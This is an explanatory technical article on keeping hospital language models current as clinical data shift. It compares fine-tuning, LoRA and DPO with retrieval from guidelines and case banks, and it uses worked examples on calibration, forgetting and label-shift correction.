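# Fine-Tuning versus Retrieval for Keeping Clinical Language Models Current as Hospital Data Change

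## How clinical data change and what that does to a language model

Hospitals use language models to summarise records, estimate patients' risks and answer clinical questions. A model's output reflects the period its training data came from, but hospital data change as different patients arrive, staff adopt new record systems and diagnostic codes, treatments improve, and professional societies revise their guidelines. A hospital can respond by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on recent data, or by using retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and supplies it with current information each time someone uses it.

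Suppose a hospital uses one language model for two jobs. The model reads discharge notes to estimate each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days, and it answers ward staff's questions about treatment, such as what blood glucose level to aim for in intensive care. Two years later, the hospital has taken over some rural practices and redesigned its note templates, and a medical society has withdrawn one of its recommendations. By then, the readmission estimates and the treatment answers may both be wrong, for different reasons.

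A language model computes its output using its weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that developers set by training. The prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model each time, such as a discharge note with an instruction. Processing a prompt does not change the weights. Labelled data are past cases paired with the right answers, here old discharge notes with a record of which patients were readmitted. Readmission labels take little work to collect but arrive at least 30 days after discharge. For many other tasks, a clinician has to read each record and write the label.

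Fine-tuning takes a base model, the general language model before any local adaptation, and trains it further on labelled data. For each case, a training program compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The new weights reflect the patterns that linked notes to readmissions in the period the cases came from.

In retrieval, a search component called the retriever compares the question or note with a store of texts and adds the closest matches to the prompt before the model answers. The store can hold guidelines, or it can be a case bank, a collection of past patients with known outcomes. With a case bank, the prompt shows several similar patients and what happened to each, followed by the new patient. When a model uses such examples to do a task without any change to its weights, this is called in-context learning.

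### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers fitted a model to and the data it now meets. Write x for the input (the note, the codes, the question) and y for the correct answer (readmitted or not, the right glucose target). P(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, P(y) how often each answer is the right one, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. The joint distribution of inputs and answers splits in two ways:

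P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. Changes in record-keeping can also cause covariate shift. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software behind its intensive care records. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, found that heart rate, stored as item 211 in the old system, became item 220045 in the new one. A fast pulse still meant the same thing, but models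 that had learned to use item 211 no longer received it. A language model that reads the words "heart rate" would avoid this problem, but new templates, abbreviations and note styles are the nearest equivalent in free text.

**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look as they did before. An outbreak of a known disease is the standard example. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a slower change in US Veterans Affairs hospitals, where the share of patients who developed acute kidney injury during their stay fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. This is not a pure example, because the patient population also grew older over those years and more patients had diabetes or a history of cancer.

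**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x) itself, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, the correct answer to a question about glucose targets in intensive care changed between 2008 and 2012. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, the protocol for a systematic review, traces tight control to a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at a single centre, where a target of 80–110 mg/dL reduced deaths. *Quantity Over Quality* recounts that two American specialist societies recommended tight control in 2007 and 2008. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) then reported the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, which randomised 6,104 patients. By day 90, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, against 24.9% of those with a target of 180 mg/dL or less. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred in 6.8% and 0.5% respectively.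 The two societies changed their target the same year, and in 2011 the American College of Physicians advised against intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds of shift occur together more often than not, and the COVID-19 epidemic supports this. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, which is covariate shift. Fever had also become a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift.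 In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) cite this second change as the reason the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures do not show how many of the alerts were false.

The relationship between a diagnosis and its outcome can keep changing during an epidemic. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* that mortality among patients with COVID-related sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals fell from 33.4% to 14.9% between early 2020 and late 2022. Mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis held steady at about 14.5%. A model fitted to data from the first wave would have learned a link between COVID-related sepsis and death that was badly out of date two years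 later.

It is also easy to mistake a change in coding for a change in how common a disease is. In October 2015 the United States moved from ICD-9 diagnostic codes to the far more detailed ICD-10. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, followed insurance claims for more than 18 million people across the change. In two of the three grouping schemes they studied, the recorded prevalence of about one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by at least 20%. Recorded heart attacks rose by 131% in the grouping the government uses to adjust payments to insurers.

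For a model that predicts this category, the jump is concept drift, because the same chart now received a different label. The payment grouping had begun to count a milder type of heart attack that it previously filed elsewhere. Another grouping had always counted it and showed no meaningful change. The jump resembles label shift because P(y) more than doubled, but the insured population had hardly changed, and if P(x) is constant while P(y) changes, P(y|x) must have changed. For a model that takes the codes as input, the switch is a covariate shift instead.

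### Written and unannounced changes

Whether anyone writes the change down matters at least as much to the choice between fine-tuning and retrieval. Changes in medical knowledge are published. Patient Safety Solutions' *Surviving Sepsis Campaign 2026 Guideline Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 sepsis guideline contains 129 statements, 46 of them new, and that its summary table marks each one as new, revised or carried over. A hospital can add such a guideline to a retrieval store on the day it appears.

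Local data usually change without documentation. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine software update can alter the definition of a variable, and that the IT department may miss a new note template. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* reports a spurious fall in certain psychosis diagnoses across ten health systems, probably caused by the way a terminology tool linked search terms to codes.

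What staff record, and when, can also change. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats this as a distinct kind of shift, which appears in the data as both covariate shift and concept drift. For example, if doctors order a blood test only for patients who look ill, the presence of a result is a warning sign. Once the test becomes part of a standard admission set, having a result no longer suggests illness. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did.

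Local practice can also differ from published evidence and recommendations. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, examined the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Tight glucose control spread slowly after a 2001 trial supported it, and the proportion of patients under tight control did not change after the NICE-SUGAR trial showed harm. According to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, intensive care units in those countries had never adopted intensive insulin therapy, despite the recommendations of the time.

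Treatment answers and risk estimates may therefore need different remedies. For treatment answers, the model lacks the new guideline, and retrieval can supply it. For risk estimates in one of those American units, the guideline would be of little use and might mislead, because it describes care that the patients were not getting. Only recent local cases with known outcomes show how patients fared under the care they did get. A hospital can use those cases for fine-tuning, or it can put them in a case bank and let the retriever add them to the prompt. Retrieval can therefore mean fetching guidelines or fetching cases, and evidence that retrieved guidelines help with treatment questions is only weak evidence that retrieved cases help with risk prediction.

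The distinction between written and unannounced change is not always clear. The date of the ICD-10 switch was public years ahead, but the effect on the data was harder to predict because only 5% of the old codes had a one-to-one equivalent, and experts had drawn up the conversion tables before clinicians began to use the new codes.

### How to tell whether a model is out of date

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of readmission, about 10 in every 100 of them should come back. (Neither measure suits free-text treatment answers, where researchers usually count the share that are correct.)

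A model can lose its calibration while its AUROC stays the same. In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 discharged patients into a high-risk group, with an estimated readmission risk of 50%, and a low-risk group, with an estimated risk of 6%. Between the first year and the second, better home care halves the number of readmissions, and nothing else about the two kinds of patient changes.

| | High-risk group (estimate 50%) | Low-risk group (estimate 6%) | Total readmitted |
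|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 160 of 320 return (50%) | 40 of 680 return (6%) | 200 |
| Year 2 | 80 of 260 return (31%) | 20 of 740 return (3%) | 100 |

In both years the high-risk group contains 80% of the patients who return and 20% of those who do not. If one patient of each kind is drawn at random, the one who returns has the higher estimate 64% of the time and the same estimate 32% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 in both years. But the estimates are no longer calibrated in year 2, when they add up to about 174 readmissions and only 100 occur. If the hospital offers a home visit to everyone with an estimated risk above 40%, it now visits 260 people whose true risk is 31%.

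EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, also became less well calibrated in practice. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) summarise its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died; by 2011 the figures were 7.6% and 2.8%. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Such calibration errors change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of cardiovascular risk with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other overestimates risk and selects 206, although its AUROC is marginally higher.

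Neither measure reveals decay without a temporal test set, in which every case comes from a later period than all the labelled training data. Many studies instead choose test cases at random from all years, so the model is trained and tested on the same mixture of years. Researchers have often had no choice. For example, the public version of the Boston intensive care records protects privacy by moving each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200, so patients cannot be put in chronological order.

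Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years of the patient records, trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. Around the 2008 software change, AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29. When they grouped 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate, the drop shrank to 0.06, even though only the format of the input had changed.

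Testing on a later period also helps to separate two questions that researchers often conflate, whether a method makes a model more accurate and whether it keeps the model accurate as the data change. If fine-tuning raises AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 on patients from the training year, and the base and fine-tuned models each lose 0.05 over the next three years, then fine-tuning was well worth doing but did not slow the decline. Researchers can see this only by comparing the two models in several successive periods, because a single period, early or late, doesn't show how accuracy changes.

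### What "without retraining" means

Advocates of retrieval often say that it keeps a model current without retraining, meaning that the language model's weights stay fixed. Other parts of the system may still change a lot: staff add and withdraw documents, new patients enter the case bank, engineers rewrite the prompt, and someone may replace or retrain the retriever. Each change can alter the answers, so the system needs testing again after each one.

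A hospital that rents its model from a vendor also cannot assume that the model's weights will stay fixed. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that the underlying model can change even when the hospital's own code does not, and that this is harder to detect than a drift in language because the inputs look the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be the ordinary randomness of a language model's output, and a different answer is not always worse. Still, to find out whether its new guidelines or cases made the difference, a hospital has to keep the model version constant while it tests them.

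## How fine-tuning and retrieval each bring new information into a model

Fine-tuning puts new information into a model's weights and can overwrite information already stored there. Retrieval adds new information to the prompt instead, but the search may return old text along with the new.

### Fine-tuning on hospital labels

Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, describe the whole procedure for developing a readmission model at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They first defined readmission as a return to hospital for any reason within 30 days of discharge. They left out notes from rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care because they wanted to predict acute readmissions.

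The hospital then has to wait for the outcome. A patient who goes home on 31 May cannot count as "not readmitted" until 30 June, so the newest complete labels are always about a month old. If the hospital retrains once a year, the newest training case is about 13 months old by the next update. Other labels take longer, such as the insurance denials that Jiang and colleagues also predicted, because the final decision can come after an appeal.

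Next, the developers pair each note with its label. The readmission dataset had 604,326 discharge notes from 421,429 patients, and a readmission followed about 11% of the notes. Jiang and colleagues turned each note into a multiple-choice question and kept only its first 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model gives each option a score, and rescaling the scores to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

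Training reduces a quantity called cross-entropy. If p is the model's probability of readmission and y is 1 for a patient who returned and 0 for one who did not, the loss for that patient is

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

For a patient who did return, an estimate of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, an estimate of 50% gives 0.69 and an estimate of 10% gives 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on a batch of notes, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

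The average loss over many similar notes is lowest when p equals the share of those patients who were readmitted. Training therefore pushes the model towards the P(y|x) of its training years. If better home care later halves readmissions, the model will still predict the old rate.

Too much training makes a model fit chance patterns in its training cases, so developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and choose among them using a validation set of labelled cases held out from training. Jiang and colleagues allowed up to 5,120 training steps but stopped early if AUROC had not improved for 300 steps. They divided the notes from January 2013 to May 2021 into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1, and set aside notes from late 2021 and from 2024 as temporal test sets. Because the validation notes came from the same years as the training notes, this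 procedure picks the checkpoint that best fits those years, which may not be the one that stays accurate longest.

Training on more unlabelled notes would not have removed the need for labelled cases. Jiang and colleagues also pretrained their own base models on hospital notes and web text, testing them at intervals. Reading comprehension improved steadily, but AUROC on the hospital prediction tasks stayed close to chance or below it until the models were trained on labelled cases.

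The same method works for written answers, with the loss summed over the tokens of a reference answer. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer patients' questions after surgery. Two clinicians wrote 600 question-and-answer pairs, 450 for training and 150 for validation. Twenty passes through the training pairs took 30 to 45 minutes, so writing the answers is the slow part of such an update. Keeping the validation and test sets separate also takes care. The team's final test had 150 questions, and the 50 emergency and off-topic ones appeared word for word in the validation set the team had used to choose the checkpoint.

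### LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the data passing through each layer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the update, and it is much smaller than d or k. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant.)

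A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original. The low rank also restricts the correction, which can respond to only eight features of the input at that point in the model, because the matrix A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to eight weighted sums and B computes all 4,096 outputs from those sums.

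Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a task needs only a simple change of this kind. In their experiments on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough even though the full rank was 12,288. They start training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

LoRA needs much less memory than training every weight, so it can make fine-tuning possible when memory is limited. Jiang and colleagues trained every weight of their smaller models but had to use LoRA for a model with 70 billion weights.

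The updates are also easy to store and swap. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add BA to W₀ before use, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The operator can later subtract BA and add a different update. A hospital could therefore keep each year's update and return to last year's if the new one performs badly.

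### Training a model to prefer new advice

Ordinary fine-tuning on a revised guideline makes the new answer more likely but does not specifically train the model to avoid the old one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both, using examples that each contain a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. For example, x could be a question about the blood glucose target in intensive care, y₊ the current limit of 180 mg/dL, and y₋ the abandoned range of 80–110 mg/dL.

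Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from an older one, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under this arrangement implies a reward for every answer:

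reward(x, y) = β · log[p_new(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

When two answers to the same question are compared, the last term cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train directly on the difference between the two rewards. The objective is to minimise the average, over all examples, of

loss = −log σ( β · log[p_new(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x)] − β · log[p_new(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x)] )

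where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the new model and the reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the current advice and halves that of the old, with β = 0.5. The difference between the rewards is then 0.69, σ is 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on the next step. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to achieve the same loss.

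The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers. This means the loss can fall even when the current advice becomes less likely, if the likelihood of the old advice drops more, so developers need to check what the model writes.

In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines. For each recommendation, they wrote a false "outdated" version, for example by changing a threshold or replacing a drug. They then trained a rank-8 LoRA update until the model preferred the current version in every pair.

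DPO requires both the old advice and the new in written form, so it suits published changes. It is a poor fit for drift in readmission risk, because nobody has written statements of the old pattern or its replacement.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the choice of training years

Training on new data can destroy abilities that a model had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces research on it back to at least 1989. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) produced it on a small scale by teaching one model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The training loss measured errors only on the new task, so it did not penalize the model for getting the earlier ones wrong.

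The usual defence is replay, which mixes earlier material into the new training:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · loss on replayed data

Here λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. When Marek and colleagues added replay, the model kept all four skills. A copy of the model from before each new task could generate the old examples, so they did not need to store them.

They also found that small models with very long initial training forget more, because a model that has absorbed nearly as much as its weights can hold must overwrite something to learn. Forgetting increases with the learning rate too. A lower rate protects old abilities but needs proportionally more training steps, whereas replay allowed fast training with little forgetting.

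LoRA can cause forgetting even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because the model's output depends on W₀ and BA together, and the correction also acts on inputs unrelated to the new task. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that standard LoRA caused severe forgetting, and that a form of replay reduced it about threefold without slowing the learning of new material. Forgetting under LoRA is reversible, because removing BA restores the base model exactly.

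Plain fine-tuning on new tasks also makes medical models worse at earlier ones, as *MedCL-Bench* (2026) found when it tested ways of training them on a sequence of biomedical tasks. Replay preserved earlier performance well but needed more computing. Methods that reserve separate weights for each task retained the most performance per hour of computing, while penalizing changes to the model helped only a little.

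A hospital wants the model to forget some things, such as the old glucose target, but keep its ability to read a note. Replaying general text or unaffected tasks serves both aims, but replaying old cases whose labels reflect an outdated pattern would teach the model that pattern again.

The same conflict arises when a hospital decides which years to train on. It can fine-tune the base model on all past cases or only on a recent window, or it can continue training last year's fine-tuned model on the newest cases alone. Continuing is quick but risks forgetting. Training on all past cases avoids that risk but blends old and new patterns. Suppose that half of a certain kind of patient returned in each of four years and 31% in the fifth, with equal numbers of patients each year. A model that cannot distinguish the years will predict a rate near the average, 46%. A model trained on the fifth year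 alone will predict a rate near 31%, but it has only a fifth of the cases to learn from.

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared models trained on all past data with models trained on a sliding window of the four most recent years or months. Their data covered cancer survival, COVID-19, intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. As the models aged, those trained on the full history were generally more reliable, with one exception. When the team cut the full history down to the size of the window, this advantage largely vanished in four of the datasets, so it probably came from the larger number of cases.

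In the cancer registry, training on older data also gave models some protection against changes in which variables were recorded. A set of variables describing the extent of the disease was added in 1988 and dropped in 2003. Models trained only on years with those variables depended on them, whereas models also trained on earlier years could work without them.

The exception was a national COVID-19 dataset with 941,140 patients and few variables, where the recent window did better regardless of the model's age. This was presumably because even a few months supplied enough cases and the disease was changing quickly. A language model that can already read clinical notes may need fewer labelled cases, which would weaken the argument for keeping old ones, but the study did not test any language models.

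### Retrieval step by step

Retrieval starts with preparing a store of documents to search. Prabha and colleagues collected about 360 pages of advice for patients recovering from surgery and split them into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. Each chunk repeated 128 tokens of its neighbour, so that an instruction at a boundary was less likely to be split. Larger chunks keep related instructions together but make the search less precise.

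An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors are stored in an index, a data structure that makes close matches quick to find. The same embedding model also turns each incoming question into a vector. If the hospital changes the embedding model, it has to embed every chunk again, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

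The usual measure of closeness between a question vector u and a text vector v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

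Searching by meaning alone is not always enough. Prabha and colleagues gave 40% of the weight to embedding similarity and 60% to shared words, because exact terms such as "drain output" matter in surgical advice. Some systems add a reranking step, in which a slower model reorders the best candidates.

The program then inserts the top chunks into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer. Prabha and colleagues settled on 20 chunks because retrieving 10 sometimes missed the relevant instruction, while retrieving 30 sometimes added repetitive or conflicting passages.

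A retrieval update can fail during the search or after it. Wu and colleagues gave their models the two closest matches from a store of 195 current recommendations, and the search found the right one 92% of the time. In the other cases, the new advice was in the store but never reached the model. Even when the new advice does reach the model, the weights still encode what the model learned before, and it may answer from that instead of from the prompt.

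A hospital can also combine the two methods. Prabha and colleagues built a hybrid system that kept the same search but used the fine-tuned model instead of the base model for the last step.

### What the store contains

The same search can run over very different data stores. One kind holds guidelines and medical literature, which contain published changes. When staff add a new document, they also have to remove or mark what it replaces, or the search will keep finding the old text.

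Retrieval can also draw on the patient's own record. The records in *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) often spanned decades and contained thousands of events, too many to fit in a prompt, so the system selects the parts that bear on a prediction. It groups laboratory results by test, picks the relevant tests and takes the latest values, and it searches diagnoses, procedures and notes separately by meaning.

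Retrieving a patient's record gives the model current information about that patient, but not about how such patients now fare. If better home care has halved readmissions, a patient's blood results and diagnoses may look exactly as they would have before. Evidence that this kind of retrieval improves predictions therefore doesn't directly show whether it keeps a model current. The model still has to get the link between the record and the risk from its weights or from elsewhere in the prompt.

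A case bank can supply that link because it shows the model how similar patients fared. If fewer of the recent patients returned to hospital, their cases give the model evidence of the change. The 30-day wait for labels still applies, but a case can enter the bank as soon as its label is complete, without waiting for the next training run.

However, any one prompt contains little evidence. If 11% of patients like this one return, a random sample of 20 will include about two who return, and about one sample in ten will include none. An estimate based on those 20 alone would typically be wrong by about 7 percentage points. Fine-tuning uses every labelled case, so its estimates are steadier, but they reflect the training period. A case bank therefore works best as a correction to what the model has already learned about the task.

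### Preferring current texts

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a text is up to date. An old recommendation and its replacement usually cover the same patients in nearly the same words and may differ only in a number or a date. Cao and colleagues note that embeddings respond weakly to exact numerical values, and *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) makes the same point about dates. A search for glucose targets in intensive care could therefore rank the old target of 80–110 mg/dL as highly as the limit that replaced it.

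Liu and colleagues add a term for time:

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the distance between the date of the text and the period the question is about, and is zero if the date falls within that period. The constant τ sets how quickly credit fades with distance, and α sets the balance between similarity and time. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days in their tests on news and other public facts, and found that the exact values made little difference.

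Suppose that a hospital chooses α = 0.7 and τ = 12 months, and a search finds two texts:

| | Similarity | Months outside the wanted period | Similarity part | Time part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older text | 0.90 | 24 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Current text | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

On similarity alone the older text would come first. With the time term, the current text wins comfortably.

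The same formula can also rank good advice too low. A current text with a similarity of only 0.55 would score 0.69 and outrank the older one, even if the current text were barely relevant and the older one were a guideline still in force. Older recommendations can remain valid, and most of the 129 statements in the 2026 sepsis guideline were not new. For guidelines, it is safer to record when each recommendation took effect and when a later one replaced it, and to exclude the replaced ones before the search begins.

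Age is a more natural guide in a case bank, because older outcomes gradually become less representative and nobody announces when they stop applying. Choosing τ is then like choosing a training window. A short τ follows recent changes closely but favours a small pool of cases, some of which match the patient poorly. A long τ gives closer matches, but from a period that may no longer be typical.

Recency can also mislead within a single patient's record, because the onset of a disease may matter as much as last week's events. Cao and colleagues therefore use a U-shaped time score, which is highest at the beginning and end of the record and lowest in the middle.

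## What theory predicts for each kind of shift

How a model fails after a shift, and what will correct it, depends on the kind of shift. For each kind, simple calculations show what to expect from a fine-tuned model that a hospital leaves unchanged, one that it fine-tunes again on recent cases, and retrieval.

### Label shift: a worked example

Suppose a hospital fine-tuned a model when 10% of patients had a certain outcome, and the figure has since risen to 20%. Patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. The model estimates a 25% risk for one new patient.

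The correct risk is easiest to find with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule takes the odds before anyone has read the patient's record and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a record is among patients with the outcome than among those without it:

odds after reading the record = likelihood ratio × odds before

A prevalence of 10% means odds of 1/9, and a risk of 25% means odds of 1/3, so the likelihood ratio for this record is 3. Label shift leaves that ratio unchanged. At the new prevalence of 20%, the starting odds are 1/4, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3/4, or a risk of 43%. The old model's estimate of 25% is therefore 18 percentage points too low for every patient with a record like this.

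In its simplest form, retrieval finds k recent patients with equally suggestive records and uses the share who had the outcome as its estimate. That share is 43% on average, but it varies by chance in a small sample. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is √(0.43 × 0.57 / k). The table compares the options, with errors in percentage points. The last column combines the two kinds of error by adding their squares and taking the square root.

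| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Systematic error | Chance error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 similar recent cases | 43% | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 20 similar recent cases | 43% | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 similar cases, 14 of them from before the rise | 30% | 13 | 10 | 16 |

With five cases, retrieval does worse than the outdated model. It does better with eight or more, provided that all the cases are recent and each retrieved patient's risk matches the new patient's.

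In the last row, 70% of the retrieved cases come from the old period, so the expected estimate is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 43%, or about 30%. Retrieving more cases in the same proportions would reduce only the chance error. Fine-tuning on pooled years has the same weakness.

A model fine-tuned on recent cases alone should come close to 43%, with a smaller chance error than retrieval's once enough labels have arrived.

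### How a language model combines cases with what it already expects

A language model does not simply average the labels in its prompt. It also has expectations from training, and combining the two can work better than either alone. Suppose that the final estimate gives weight w to the retrieved share and 1 − w to the old model's 25%. If B is the old model's error and S is the standard error of the retrieved share, the best weight is

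w = B² / (B² + S²)

With 20 recent cases, this gives w = 0.72 and an overall error of about 9 points. With five cases, it gives w = 0.39 and an error of about 14 points, so even a sample too small to use alone improves on the old model. Biau and Boyer derive an optimal balance of this kind for each query in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*. In practice, the hospital does not know B, because finding it would require the right answer.

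It also cannot set w directly, because the balance depends on how the language model handles its prompt. Gupta, Corona and colleagues studied this with small open models and biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating the coin's true bias in the prompt had little effect on models that had not been trained to follow instructions, which still gave heads a probability of around 60–80%. Examples had more effect. Three flips noticeably improved the estimates, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

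The models' updates largely followed Bayes' rule, except that earlier coin flips counted for less than later ones. This discounting is useful when the coin changes, as it did halfway through one experiment. If clinical models behave the same way, it would make sense to list the most recent patients last in the prompt.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that models use the labels in a prompt but do not weigh the examples equally. The models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from their original training. In the worked example, those preferences would pull the estimate back towards the old 25%.

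Newer models can do the calculation properly if they can reason first or run code. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments, starting from probabilities the researchers had set. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version of the task, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula existed.

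However, better computation cannot make up for having few cases. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* splits the error of in-context learning into two parts. The first is how far the model falls short of the best possible use of its prompt, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even with that best use. Only more or better evidence can reduce the second part.

### Correcting for a new prevalence directly

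For label shift, a hospital that knows the new prevalence needs neither fine-tuning nor retrieval. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction as a formula. If p is the old model's estimate, then

new risk = a·p / [a·p + b·(1 − p)]

where a is the new prevalence divided by the old, and b is the same ratio for patients without the outcome. In the example, a = 20/10 = 2 and b = 80/90 = 0.89. The formula gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.67), which is 43% again. It assumes that the old model was well calibrated at the old prevalence and that only the prevalence has changed.

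This correction uses recent labels efficiently because every recent patient helps measure the prevalence, even those who don't resemble the new patient. A random sample of 500 recent labels estimates a prevalence of 20% to within about 1.8 points, which leaves an error of about 3 points in the corrected risk. The same 500 labels might include only a few patients similar enough for retrieval.

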